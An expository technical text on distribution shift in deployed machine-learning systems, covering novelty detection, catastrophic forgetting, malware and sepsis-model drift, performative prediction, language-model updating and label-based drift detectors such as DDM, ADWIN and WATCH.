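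| Score | ResNet50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 85.8% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis, vectors scaled to equal length | 82.3% | 65.0% | 74.8% |

The best of the 168 combinations of network and detector missed 64.4%. It used DINOv3-7B with a variant of the Mahalanobis score, although the plain version of that score was the worst entry in the table. A bank that chose a detector based on published results for another network could therefore end up with one that performs poorly on its own.

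These images are hard partly because they were chosen from ones that people had already mistaken for known classes. Most novel inputs may be easier. EVA02-L with its best detector missed 1.2% of plant images and 16.9% of the images in NINCO, a carefully checked set of unfamiliar objects. Some older benchmarks make detection look harder than it is because they contain images of known classes. Using cleaned samples from eleven of them lowered the average miss rate from 22.6% to 12.2%.

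A more accurate classifier is not always better at detecting novelty. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard version and then declined slightly. They also found that low confidence can reflect an ordinary mistake rather than novelty. Ranking images by confidence placed a known image as more familiar than a novel one 91% of the time if the network had classified the known image correctly, but only 68% of the time if it had not. The figures were 89% and 84% for nearest neighbours, and about 90% in both cases for GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers.

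Vision-language models allow a different approach. They compare an image with written names, so engineers can add names of things outside the known classes and flag an image that matches one of those better. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this with eight models on their 655 images:

| Extra names | Average share missed |
|---|---|
| None (best ordinary score) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words far from the known classes | 74.6% |
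| Close relatives of each known class, from a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the 655 images | 13.8% |

The models can evidently distinguish most of these images once they have the right word, so the main obstacle is guessing that word in advance. The best word list also depends on the kind of novelty. On the plant images, the list of dictionary words missed 1.2% and the list of close relatives missed 40.4%. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), the proposed method showed a similar gap, missing 18% of texture images but 61% of the NINCO images, which are closer to the known classes.

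Larger and newer models still have this problem. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts and found that later releases did not always recognise more of them.

### Why most alarms can be false

A bank can set the false alarm rate without any examples of novelty by choosing a threshold that flags, say, 5% of known payments, but it can't work out from known payments alone how many novel ones it will miss.

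Suppose scams have just appeared and make up 1% of payments, and the detector catches 90% of them. Out of 10,000 payments, it flags 90 of the 100 scams and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate payments. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

Catching more scams would barely change this. If the detector caught 99%, about 17% of alarms would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share to 65%, if the detector still caught 90% of scams. The share also rises as the new class becomes more common. With the original detector, two-thirds of alarms would be right if scams made up 10% of payments, so alarms are least reliable when the class has just appeared.

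Zollicoffer and colleagues object that choosing a threshold for what counts as a significant change requires some prior idea of the novelties to come. Their alternative is for programs with a world model, a network that predicts what the program will observe next. The world model normally describes the current situation using both the program's history and the latest image. The method compares this full description with descriptions made from less information, and treats the situation as normal if

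gap(history only) ≤ gap(neither) − gap(image only)

where each gap is the divergence between the full description and the reduced one. In a familiar environment the history predicts the situation well, so the left side is small. An unforeseen image can increase the left side and reduce the right, which triggers an alarm without a hand-set threshold. A fraud classifier has no such world model, so the bank still has to choose a threshold and pay for the checks it causes.

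### From an alarm to a new class

Until the network learns the new class, the system needs a safe default response. Liu and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should slow down for an unknown object. A bank could hold a flagged payment for review. Novelty that is irrelevant to the task may need no response.

**Collecting examples.** The system stores the inputs it flags, and in the example 85% of these are false alarms. The 10 scams it misses in every 10,000 payments are probably the ones that look most like ordinary payments. A network trained only on the flagged scams may keep missing them, so the bank should add scams it learns about in other ways, such as through customer complaints.

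**Grouping them.** A single strange payment is weak evidence of a new class, but 90 similar ones suggest there is one. Grouping similar inputs can therefore filter out many false alarms, provided the false alarms are scattered. Such methods assume that samples close together come from the same concept, as *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025) notes in its survey of them. When that assumption fails, grouping can split one class into several groups or merge two classes into one group. A tight group may also be an old class whose inputs have shifted.

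Komorniczak's artificial streams show that novelty detection can depend heavily on the distance between classes. MINAS, a cluster-based detector, recognised 87% of novel examples when nine new classes were well separated from the others, but only 5% when they were close. In both cases it accepted about 98% of known examples. ECSMiner, also cluster-based, detected 99.6% of the well-separated novelties but wrongly flagged 34% of known examples as novel.

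**Labelling the groups.** Someone has to decide what each group is and whether it deserves a class. Some suspected novelties turn out to belong to known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 ImageNet images that earlier annotators had not assigned to any class. Two or three people checked them and found that 655 belonged to a new class and 962 showed a known one, while 980 remained undecided. The 655 images came from 522 classes, too few per class to train on. The bank also has to wait for labels, because a customer may take weeks to realise that a payment was a scam.

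**Adding an output.** The last layer has one row of weights per class, so a third class needs a third row. If the hidden layer produces 100 numbers, that means 100 new weights and one constant. As long as all the old weights stay fixed, the new output takes the same proportion from each old probability:

P_after(old class j) = P_before(j) × (1 − P(new class))

The odds of fraud versus legitimate therefore stay the same. But if the hidden layer represents scams and ordinary payments the same way, no values for the new row will separate them. The bank then has to change the earlier layers too, which can damage what the network has already learned.

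**Training without forgetting.** Training only on the new examples is the most obvious mistake. Each scam raises the score for "scam" and lowers the other two, and there are no fraud or legitimate payments in the training data to reverse the change. The network can then lower its loss most easily by answering "scam" every time. In the example with 10% scams, that would raise the error from 0.244 to 0.90. Losing earlier abilities through new training is called catastrophic forgetting. Cossu and colleagues describe it in a network that learns handwritten digits two at a time. With plain further training, its accuracy on the earlier digits falls almost to zero because it predicts only the latest pair.

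The most popular remedy is replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training:

loss = α × (average loss on stored examples) + (1 − α) × (average loss on new examples)

Engineers typically set α to ½. This gives scams half the weight in training even if they make up 10% of payments, so the network will overestimate the probability of a scam. The label-shift formula can correct this if the stored examples have the old class proportions. It multiplies the scam probability by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the other probabilities by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, then rescales them all to sum to one. A scam probability of 50% becomes 10%.

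Replay reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. A few stored examples represent a class only roughly, the network can overfit to them, and its last layer tends to favour the new classes. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, also found that networks forget some old classes more than others, even when every old class has an equal share of the stored examples. They measured forgetting as the proportion of its original accuracy on a class that the network had lost. In 12% of the training steps that added classes, the network lost much of its accuracy on the worst-affected class but became slightly more accurate on the least-affected one than when it first learned it. The best predictor of forgetting was how much the weight changes based on a class's stored examples differed from those based on its full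 data. The bank should therefore test each old class separately, since an average could hide the loss of most of its fraud detection.

Much of this research assumes that the system cannot keep all its old data. A bank often can, and then replaying only a small sample saves computation but has few other advantages. If there are only a few examples of the new class, another option is to store the average hidden-layer vector of each class and assign each input to the class with the nearest average. Adding a class then requires storing one more average, without changing the weights. Bhatti and colleagues found that methods of this kind reduced forgetting on CIFAR-10.

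Replay also requires the old labels to still be correct. Cossu and colleagues warn that when old and new examples contradict each other, training on both can prevent the network from settling on either rule.

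## Deployed systems in which several kinds of change occur together

In real systems, several things change together, and people have to infer which ones from a few measured rates. Most of the fraud examples were simpler, because one thing changed at a time and the size of the change was obvious. The mix of changes differs among malware detectors, hospital alerts, credit models and language models.

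### Android malware

A malware detector classifies apps using features such as the permissions they request. Attackers alter old malware to escape detection. The SoumniBot trojan, for example, obfuscates the file in which an Android app declares its components. Attackers also release new families of related malicious programs. A new family is a new class for a detector that identifies families, but a new member of an existing class for one that only labels apps as malware or benign.

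Researchers long tested detectors on random splits of their data, which hid both problems. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two published detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It reports F1 scores, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware). With random splits, a linear classifier called DREBIN scored 0.91, and MaMaDroid, which uses the pattern of calls between an app's functions, scored 0.83. With training on 2014 and testing on the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. A neural network with the same inputs as DREBIN scored 0.64 on that later data. A random split tends to put relatives of the test samples into the training set, but a deployed detector has to classify apps from families that did not exist when it was trained.

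Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extended the test to about a million apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained on 2013 and 2014, except for the last month of each year, which they kept for testing. Their neural network gave these results:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
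| 2016–2017 | 57% | 52% | 4.0% |
| 2018–2025 | 48% | 64% | 1.1% |

The miss rate is the probability that the network classifies malware as benign, so for a fixed network it depends only on what malware looks like, P(X|Y). Label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged and could not have raised the miss rate from 2.5% to 52%, so the appearance of malware must have changed. Benign apps still looked benign to the network, since false alarms remained rare.

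Old and new malware families both contributed, though their proportions are hard to determine. Of the 375 families that the researchers could identify in 2016, 179 were new to the dataset. In 2018, more than half of the malware samples had no identified relatives. Among ten families present every year until 2024, most kept similar features, but three changed sharply around 2017 and 2018. When attackers imitate features that used to indicate a benign app, P(Y|X) changes, which is concept drift. Malware whose features lie outside the support of the training data is an example of novelty.

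Part of the later fall in F1 is due to malware becoming rarer in the dataset. It made up 48% of the apps from 2022 but 1.6% of those from 2024, partly because the source archive had few recent samples that met the labelling rule. As with the scam alarms, this lowers precision. A detector that catches 36% of malware and flags 1.3% of benign apps has an F1 of 0.52 if 40% of apps are malware, but 0.33 if 1.6% are. The change in class proportions could therefore account for much of the drop between 2023 and 2024, which Haque and colleagues treat as evidence of drift.

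For a two-class detector, retraining helps, and a few well-chosen labels provide much of the benefit. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN every month on all the new apps, which raised its average F1 from 0.58 to 0.82 but required 71,988 labels over two years. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions required 709 labels and raised F1 to 0.71. With 17,989 labels, the detector performed as well as it did with the full set. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the full set would take 900 days, and labelling the 709 apps would take nine.

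They also tried withholding the least confident decisions. This raised DREBIN's score to 0.72 without new training, though someone would have to inspect the 10,283 apps set aside. It lowered MaMaDroid's score to 0.28, which fits the earlier finding that confidence is an unreliable sign of novelty. Distance from the known classes is also unreliable. CADE, which flags samples far from those classes, had an F1 of 0.89 on an older dataset but 0.44 on LAMDA, where it flagged 17% of benign apps.

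Even with monthly retraining, DREBIN scored below the 0.91 it reached on a random split, probably partly because new malware appears between updates. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, also warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

Haque and colleagues then compared the two-class task with naming the family, using networks they updated once a year. The scores below are F1 averaged over all years in the dataset, measured after the 2024 update.

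| Update method | Malware or benign | Which of 154 families |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on the new year | 83% | 13% |
| Add replay from a small store of old samples | 85% | 12% |
| Retrain from scratch on all years | 88% | 82% |

The two-class network forgets little because every year's data include examples of both classes. But each year's data contain only some of the malware families, and 2024 had far fewer than 2022, so a network trained last on 2024 forgets most of the families missing from that year. A company that only wants to block malware can therefore update its network on new data alone, but one that wants to identify the malware's family should keep its archive and retrain on all of it.

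### Hospital predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The university's hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021).

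| | 3 weeks before first case | 3 weeks after | 5 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients. This covariate shift raises the share of patients with alerts even if nobody is sicker than before, but it can't explain the whole increase. If none of the missing patients would have had alerts, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than usual, or whom the model scored as sicker.

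According to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the alerts were spurious, and the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This change is concept drift. For example, if 30 of 100 patients with a fever have bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 brings in another 100, of whom five have it, the probability of bacterial sepsis given a fever falls from 0.30 to 0.175.

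This explanation is plausible, but the alert counts don't confirm it, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave died or were moved to intensive care. Many of the additional alerts may therefore have been for patients who were in danger.

COVID-19 was also a novelty, since no patient in the training data had it. Whether it needed its own class depended on what staff did after an alert. Hospitals had built many of their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, so even a correct warning about a COVID-19 patient could lead to the wrong treatment. The bank had the same problem with scams, because it wanted to respond to them by phoning the customer instead of blocking the card.

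New routines may have added to the confusion. In the letter's *Supplement*, Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order contributed more to a model's predictions than the result did. If a hospital starts ordering a standard set of tests for every new patient, such a model's risk scores can rise even though the patients are no sicker.

Michigan stopped using the model's alerts, which was not one of the five responses described earlier. Retraining would have required labelled data from COVID-19 patients, and there was hardly any. Adding COVID-19 test results as an input would have separated the two groups of feverish patients, but the training data contained no positive results. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of over 109,000 cases at a German university hospital, notes that nobody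 could foresee at the start how much the data would change, so researchers could adapt their models only in retrospect.

For less abrupt changes, Finlayson and colleagues recommend in their letter different remedies for different causes. If a disease becomes more or less common, they suggest recalibrating first and retraining if necessary, much as for label shift. If a new treatment changes patients' risks, as statins did for heart disease, they suggest retraining on data collected after it was adopted. After an unexpected event, whether to retrain the model or temporarily deactivate it depends on the cause.

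Hospitals have more time to act on slow changes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. Retraining every few years could keep up with a change this slow, but it would not have helped Michigan in the spring of 2020.

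A new disease can also cause too few warnings. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza levels in the United States, relied heavily on seasonal patterns and missed the H1N1 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season. Inputs that capture seasonality are useful in ordinary winters but can cause errors when the disease is new.

### Models that change what they predict

Alerts can also change the outcomes they predict. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the warning will look like a false alarm in next year's training data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of such feedback. Their first example is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it expects to default. The higher interest makes default more likely, so P(Y|X) depends on the model. Borrowers may also change their inputs,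 for instance by opening or closing credit lines to get a better score.

The theory writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. Repeated retraining means deploying a model, collecting the data that result, and finding the best weights for those data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the expected loss on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same weights. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the resulting data.

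A toy example by Perdomo and colleagues, retold here with borrowers instead of coins, shows the difference. Suppose 70% of risky borrowers would default if the bank charged everyone the same, and each percentage point the bank predicts above 50% raises the true default rate by 0.25 points. If the bank predicts a 70% default rate, the true rate is 75%. When it retrains and predicts 75%, the true rate rises to 76.25%. With further retraining, the predicted and true rates converge at about 76.7%. If safe borrowers' default rates mirror these around 50%, the mean squared error at that point is about 0.179.

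The optimal model has a lower error, 0.170, but it predicts a default rate of 90% for risky borrowers, and the resulting interest rates raise their actual default rate to 80%. The prediction is ten points too high, but the outcomes have become easier to predict. A bank that minimises this loss therefore has a reason to overstate the risk of default, which harms its customers. Performative optimality is a questionable goal unless the loss also includes that harm.

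**When retraining settles down.** Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move for a given change in the weights. This distance is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes when the weights or the data change. γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss over all directions in weight space, and a loss with γ > 0 is called strongly convex.

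The proof compares two deployed models. If they differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd. This changes the gradient by at most βεd, and because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the best weights move by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is below 1, the difference shrinks with every round. At 0.5, it takes ten rounds to reduce the distance from the stable model to a thousandth, and at 0.9 it takes 66. Each round includes waiting for labels, so a bank whose loans take a year to go bad could wait decades. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that the process reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice people stop when the weights hardly change.

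Without these conditions, retraining can go on forever. Suppose that all drivers avoid a road if the forecast probability of a jam is at least one half, and all take it otherwise. A forecast of 1 produces no jam, so the retrained model forecasts 0. That produces a jam, so the next model forecasts 1 again. No forecast is stable. The forecast that minimizes squared error is 0.5, which is still always off by one half. An error monitor would trigger retraining after every round, and the retrained model would be wrong each time.

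The guarantee from Perdomo and colleagues does not carry over to neural networks, because a network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, but a network's loss can have several, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights and leaves the outputs the same. Perdomo and colleagues also show that strong convexity is essential to their guarantee, since retraining can cycle without it however small ε is. Their finite-sample version is also a problem for networks with many inputs, because the amount of data it requires grows exponentially with the number of features.

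Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by measuring changes in predictions instead of weights. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, even though it is not in the weights. Their condition for convergence is

√(Cε) M/γ < 1

where γ is now the curvature with respect to the predictions, M is the largest gradient with respect to them, and C limits how much the mix of inputs can differ from the original one. The sensitivity ε uses a stricter distance, the χ² divergence. If the set of functions that the network can represent is not convex, which is the usual case for a fixed architecture, the theorem promises only that retraining will end up near a stable classifier.

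The χ² divergence is finite only if the distributions have the same support. The theorem therefore covers people who switch between known kinds of behaviour, such as users who reword a rejected post to resemble accepted ones, but not malware authors who react to a detector by inventing something new. Both theories also assume that each retraining finds the best possible weights and that the same model always produces the same data, so they leave out every other source of drift.

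When there is feedback, old data can keep the model from overreacting, whereas after an abrupt concept drift it is often best to discard them. If the road forecaster retrains on all past rounds instead of only the latest, its forecasts go 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and approach the optimal 0.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems, and reports faster convergence in experiments.

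### Language models with a training cutoff

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its training data end at a cutoff date. The latest version of the programming library PyTorch was 1.8 at one point in 2021 and 2.4 at one point in 2024, so the correct answer to the same question changed, which is concept drift. A library first released after the cutoff is a novelty. Unlike a new malware family, it needs no new output, because the model can spell an unfamiliar name with its existing tokens. Retraining with the same outputs is therefore enough for both kinds of change.

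In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared ways to keep a language model up to date, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion weights on the first month's pages, updated them every month, and compared their perplexity with that of models trained from scratch about every two years on all the pages collected by then. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the text that actually follows.

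The table gives the logarithm of each model's perplexity relative to that of a model trained from scratch on all the months. Lower is better, and 0.05 means a perplexity about 5% higher. Each model was tested on text from around the time of its latest update, except in the second row. In the replay column, half of each month's training text came from earlier months, and the weight updates became smaller over the years.

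| Test text | New months only | With replay | From scratch every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, current month | −0.011 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Web pages, earlier months | 0.082 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Wikipedia, changed facts | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged facts | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Stack Overflow (programming answers) | 0.045 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch manual | −0.002 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
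| NumPy manual | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.008 |

On general web pages, continued training with replay did about as well as full retraining on old text and better on current text, while using 2.6 times less computation. The advantage on current text comes partly from the schedule, since a model retrained from scratch every two years is often out of date. Not updating a model at all was clearly worse. On months after their latest update, the models in all three columns had a log-perplexity about 0.15 above the reference.

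The best share of old data depended on how fast a subject changed. Replay hurt performance on PyTorch, which dates from 2016, because many of the replayed pages are older than the library. It helped on NumPy, an older library that appears mostly in the earlier collections, but full retraining helped much more. A single replay setting for the whole web is therefore a compromise between subjects that need data from different periods.

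Forgetting was milder for facts than for web pages in general. Even without replay, performance on Wikipedia text from a given month often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's pages. New web pages repeat old facts, which has some of the same effect as replay. They also repeat outdated facts, so training on a newer collection can teach a model both the old and the new answer to the same question.

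Li and colleagues found no method that beat full retraining on every test. On 22 standard tasks that do not depend on the date, full retraining scored 50.6 and continued training with replay scored 49.3. Their tests of changing knowledge measured only perplexity, because versions that scored answers as right or wrong were too noisy. A model that gets better at predicting the names in a revised article may still answer questions about the article incorrectly.

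Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and supply current documents with each question. This handles a changed fact the same way recording a hidden variable does. The right answer to "What is the latest version?" changes over time, but how it depends on the question and the current release notes stays the same. A document can also introduce a name the model has never seen. Updating the document collection takes minutes, whereas even monthly training leaves the model up to a month behind.

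Supplying documents works only if the search finds the right one and the model follows it instead of the answer it learned in training. An outdated page can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Documents are also a poor substitute for training when a change affects thousands of small habits, such as how programmers use a library, because no short extract contains them all. Li and colleagues did not compare this option with the other two. Supplying documents seems the natural first choice for isolated facts that change often, while continued training seems better suited to broad changes in language and practice.

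## What monitoring can tell apart, with and without labels

Alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model rose at the start of the pandemic, but alert counts alone could not show whether the model had become less accurate. Without labels, concept drift can be undetectable, and several other changes can be indistinguishable from one another.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Suppose the bank could be in either of two worlds. In both, 80% of payments are type A and 20% are type B. In one world the fraud rate for type A is still 0.1, so the classifier's error is 0.16. In the other it has risen to 0.7, and the error is 0.64. If payments are independent, the probability of observing the inputs x₁, …, xₘ is

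P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₘ)

in both worlds, because the fraud rates do not enter into it. A monitor without labels has only these inputs and whatever the network computes from them, such as its confidence. It therefore raises an alarm with the same probability in both worlds. If the bank sets the monitor to give a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, the monitor has a 5% chance of detecting the drift, which is no better than raising alarms at random. More data or a cleverer statistic would not help.

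Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) say in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that their method can find only changes that involve P(X). But according to Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, many methods presented as detecting concept drift monitor only P(X).

Unlabelled data can reveal more if the bank assumes some connection between P(X) and P(Y|X):

- *Each class still looks the same.* This is label shift. The mix of inputs then reveals the new class rates, and the correction formula gives the new P(Y|X).
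- *The rule has not changed.* This is covariate shift. Old labels and importance weights then give the new error rate, but the bank has assumed the very thing it may have wanted to check.
- *The rule changes only when the inputs do.* Pham and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind unlabelled drift detectors. It is plausible if a new kind of fraud involves unusual purchases, but not if fraudsters imitate ordinary customers.
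- *Future drifts will resemble past ones.* Tan and colleagues consider a company that used labels to check many earlier periods for drift and then stops labelling. It can use those verdicts to interpret new changes in the inputs.

The bank can't confirm its chosen assumption from the unlabelled data, as the earlier fall in type B from 20% to 11% of payments showed.

### Comparing old and new inputs

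A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. For a single input such as payment type, the bank can compare each type's share of old and new payments. If type B makes up 20% of 1,000 old payments and 11% of 1,000 new ones, the difference is 5.6 standard errors, far more than chance would produce.

Inputs with many features need a measure of distance between whole sets of examples. Tan and colleagues proceed as follows:

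1. Divide the training set, a reference set of other old data and the new data into n batches of k examples each.
2. Measure the distance from each training batch to one reference batch, and from the same training batch to one new batch.
3. Subtract one distance from the other. If the inputs have not changed, these differences average zero.
4. Raise an alarm if a t-test finds that their average differs significantly from zero.

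The reference set is necessary because some distances are positive even between two samples from the same distribution. One possible distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of examples within each set with their similarity across the two sets. A permutation test is the usual way to judge such a distance. It pools the sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance each time. With 5,000 examples per set, 50 batches and 1,000 random splits, the batched method needs about 50,000 times fewer comparisons between examples than the permutation test.

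Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Khan and Sadaoui describe a detector called D3 that raises an alarm if the classifier's AUC is too high. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen new example higher than a randomly chosen old one. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable.

Testing features separately creates a risk of false alarms. With 100 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, tests each feature at the 0.05% level, which makes small changes harder to detect.

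Very large samples have the opposite problem, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant. With a million payments in each set, a rise in type B from 20% to 20.2% is 3.5 standard errors, but it would raise the fraud classifier's error only from 0.1600 to 0.1606. An alarm based only on inputs, including one from a novelty score, is therefore a reason to obtain some labels but not enough for a diagnosis.

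### How many labels a change takes

With labels, the bank can compare the error rate in an old window of payments with the rate in a new one. Let the true rates be p₁ and p₂. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change, each window needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labels. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

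| Rise in error | Labels in each window |
|---|---|
| 0.16 to 0.18 | about 5,500 |
| 0.16 to 0.64 | about 13 |

Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. The malware study cites an estimate of 80 labels a day, and at that rate 5,500 labels would take 69 days. If the bank already knew the old error rate almost exactly from a large archive, it would need only about 2,700 new labels to detect the smaller rise, which would still take more than a month.

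The labels have to come from a random sample of payments. Suppose the bank investigates only the payments that the classifier flags, all of which are type B. When the fraud rate for type A rises to 0.7, 60% of flagged payments are still fraudulent, and the bank learns nothing about the frauds it is missing. Thirteen labels may be enough to reveal a large drift, but if they take 30 days to arrive, the bank can't discover the drift any sooner.

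Pham and colleagues tried to reduce the number of labels the telecoms company Ericsson needed for monitoring. An earlier method had needed labels for 5% of the data on average, and sometimes for all of it. Their method, CDSeer, groups recent inputs into clusters and asks experts to label at most 1% of the inputs. It spreads these labels to similar inputs and trains a second network, the inspector, on the labelled data. An error-based detector then treats disagreements between the inspector and the deployed network as errors. On Ericsson's data, CDSeer improved precision by 57.1% and used 99% fewer labels than the earlier method.

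This works only if similar inputs usually have the same answer. In the fraud example, copying one label to a hundred type A payments adds no information about their fraud rate. A few labels can reveal a large change in such data, but not a rise from 0.16 to 0.18.

### Detectors that run continuously

A bank that ran a test at the 5% significance level on fresh data every week would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changed. Drift detectors such as DDM and ADWIN instead track a model's errors one at a time.

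**DDM**, the Drift Detection Method, tracks the error rate p over all labelled predictions since its last reset, along with its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/t) after t predictions. It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and compares the current values with them:

warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

Khan and Sadaoui give these levels for RDDM, a variant of DDM. Detectors of this kind can start storing examples once they reach the warning level, so some recent data are ready for retraining if the drift alarm follows.

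Suppose the fraud classifier has had an error rate of 0.16 over 10,000 labelled payments. If its true error rate jumps to 0.64 and mistakes occur at exactly that rate, DDM raises the drift alarm after about 155 more labels. It needs about 6,800 to detect a jump to 0.18. If the jump to 0.64 comes after 100,000 payments instead of 10,000, DDM needs about 485 labels, because each new error changes the longer average less. RDDM discards outdated examples to avoid this delay.

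**ADWIN**, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and considers different ways to split it into an older and a newer part. It signals drift and drops the older part if the two error rates differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4W/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

W is the length of the whole window, n_old and n_new are the lengths of the parts, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. With 10,000 old labels and δ = 0.01, ADWIN needs about 33 new labels to detect the jump to 0.64. It would normally never detect the jump to 0.18, because even with unlimited new labels m cannot exceed 10,000, which keeps ε above 0.027, and the true difference is only 0.02. The threshold is cautious because it must hold for every possible split.

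Neither detector identifies the cause of an alarm. The table lists the changes from earlier sections and the old classifier's error under each.

| Change | Share of type B | Overall error | Error on type A | Error on type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Covariate shift (type B grows) | 70% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Label shift (fraud falls to 2%) | 11% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
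| Concept drift (type A fraud rate 0.3) | 20% | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Concept drift (type A fraud rate 0.7) | 20% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The overall error is almost the same for the covariate shift and the smaller concept drift, although only the drift makes the classifier's probabilities wrong. Under label shift the error falls, so a detector triggered by rising error raises no alarm, even though correcting the probabilities would cut the error to 0.02. Hinder and colleagues warn more generally that monitoring a model's loss can miss drift, because the loss is only loosely connected to real drift and the connection depends heavily on the type of model.

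Together, the four numbers in each row distinguish the cases. Covariate shift changes only the mix of payments, these concept drifts change only the error on each type, and label shift changes both. A real network receives too many kinds of input for the bank to measure the error on each, so the bank needs a method that makes the same comparison without listing them.

### WATCH and betting against "no change"

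*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, based on betting. Its main monitor needs the true label for each prediction and works in three steps.

**Scoring.** Each labelled example gets a score that is high if the network's prediction was poor. For a classifier, the score could be 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The monitor ranks each new score among the scores of n older examples, called the calibration set:

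p = (number of scores above the new one + u × number equal to it) / (n + 1)

The count of equal scores includes the new example's own score, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The result is a conformal p-value, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 if the new example comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

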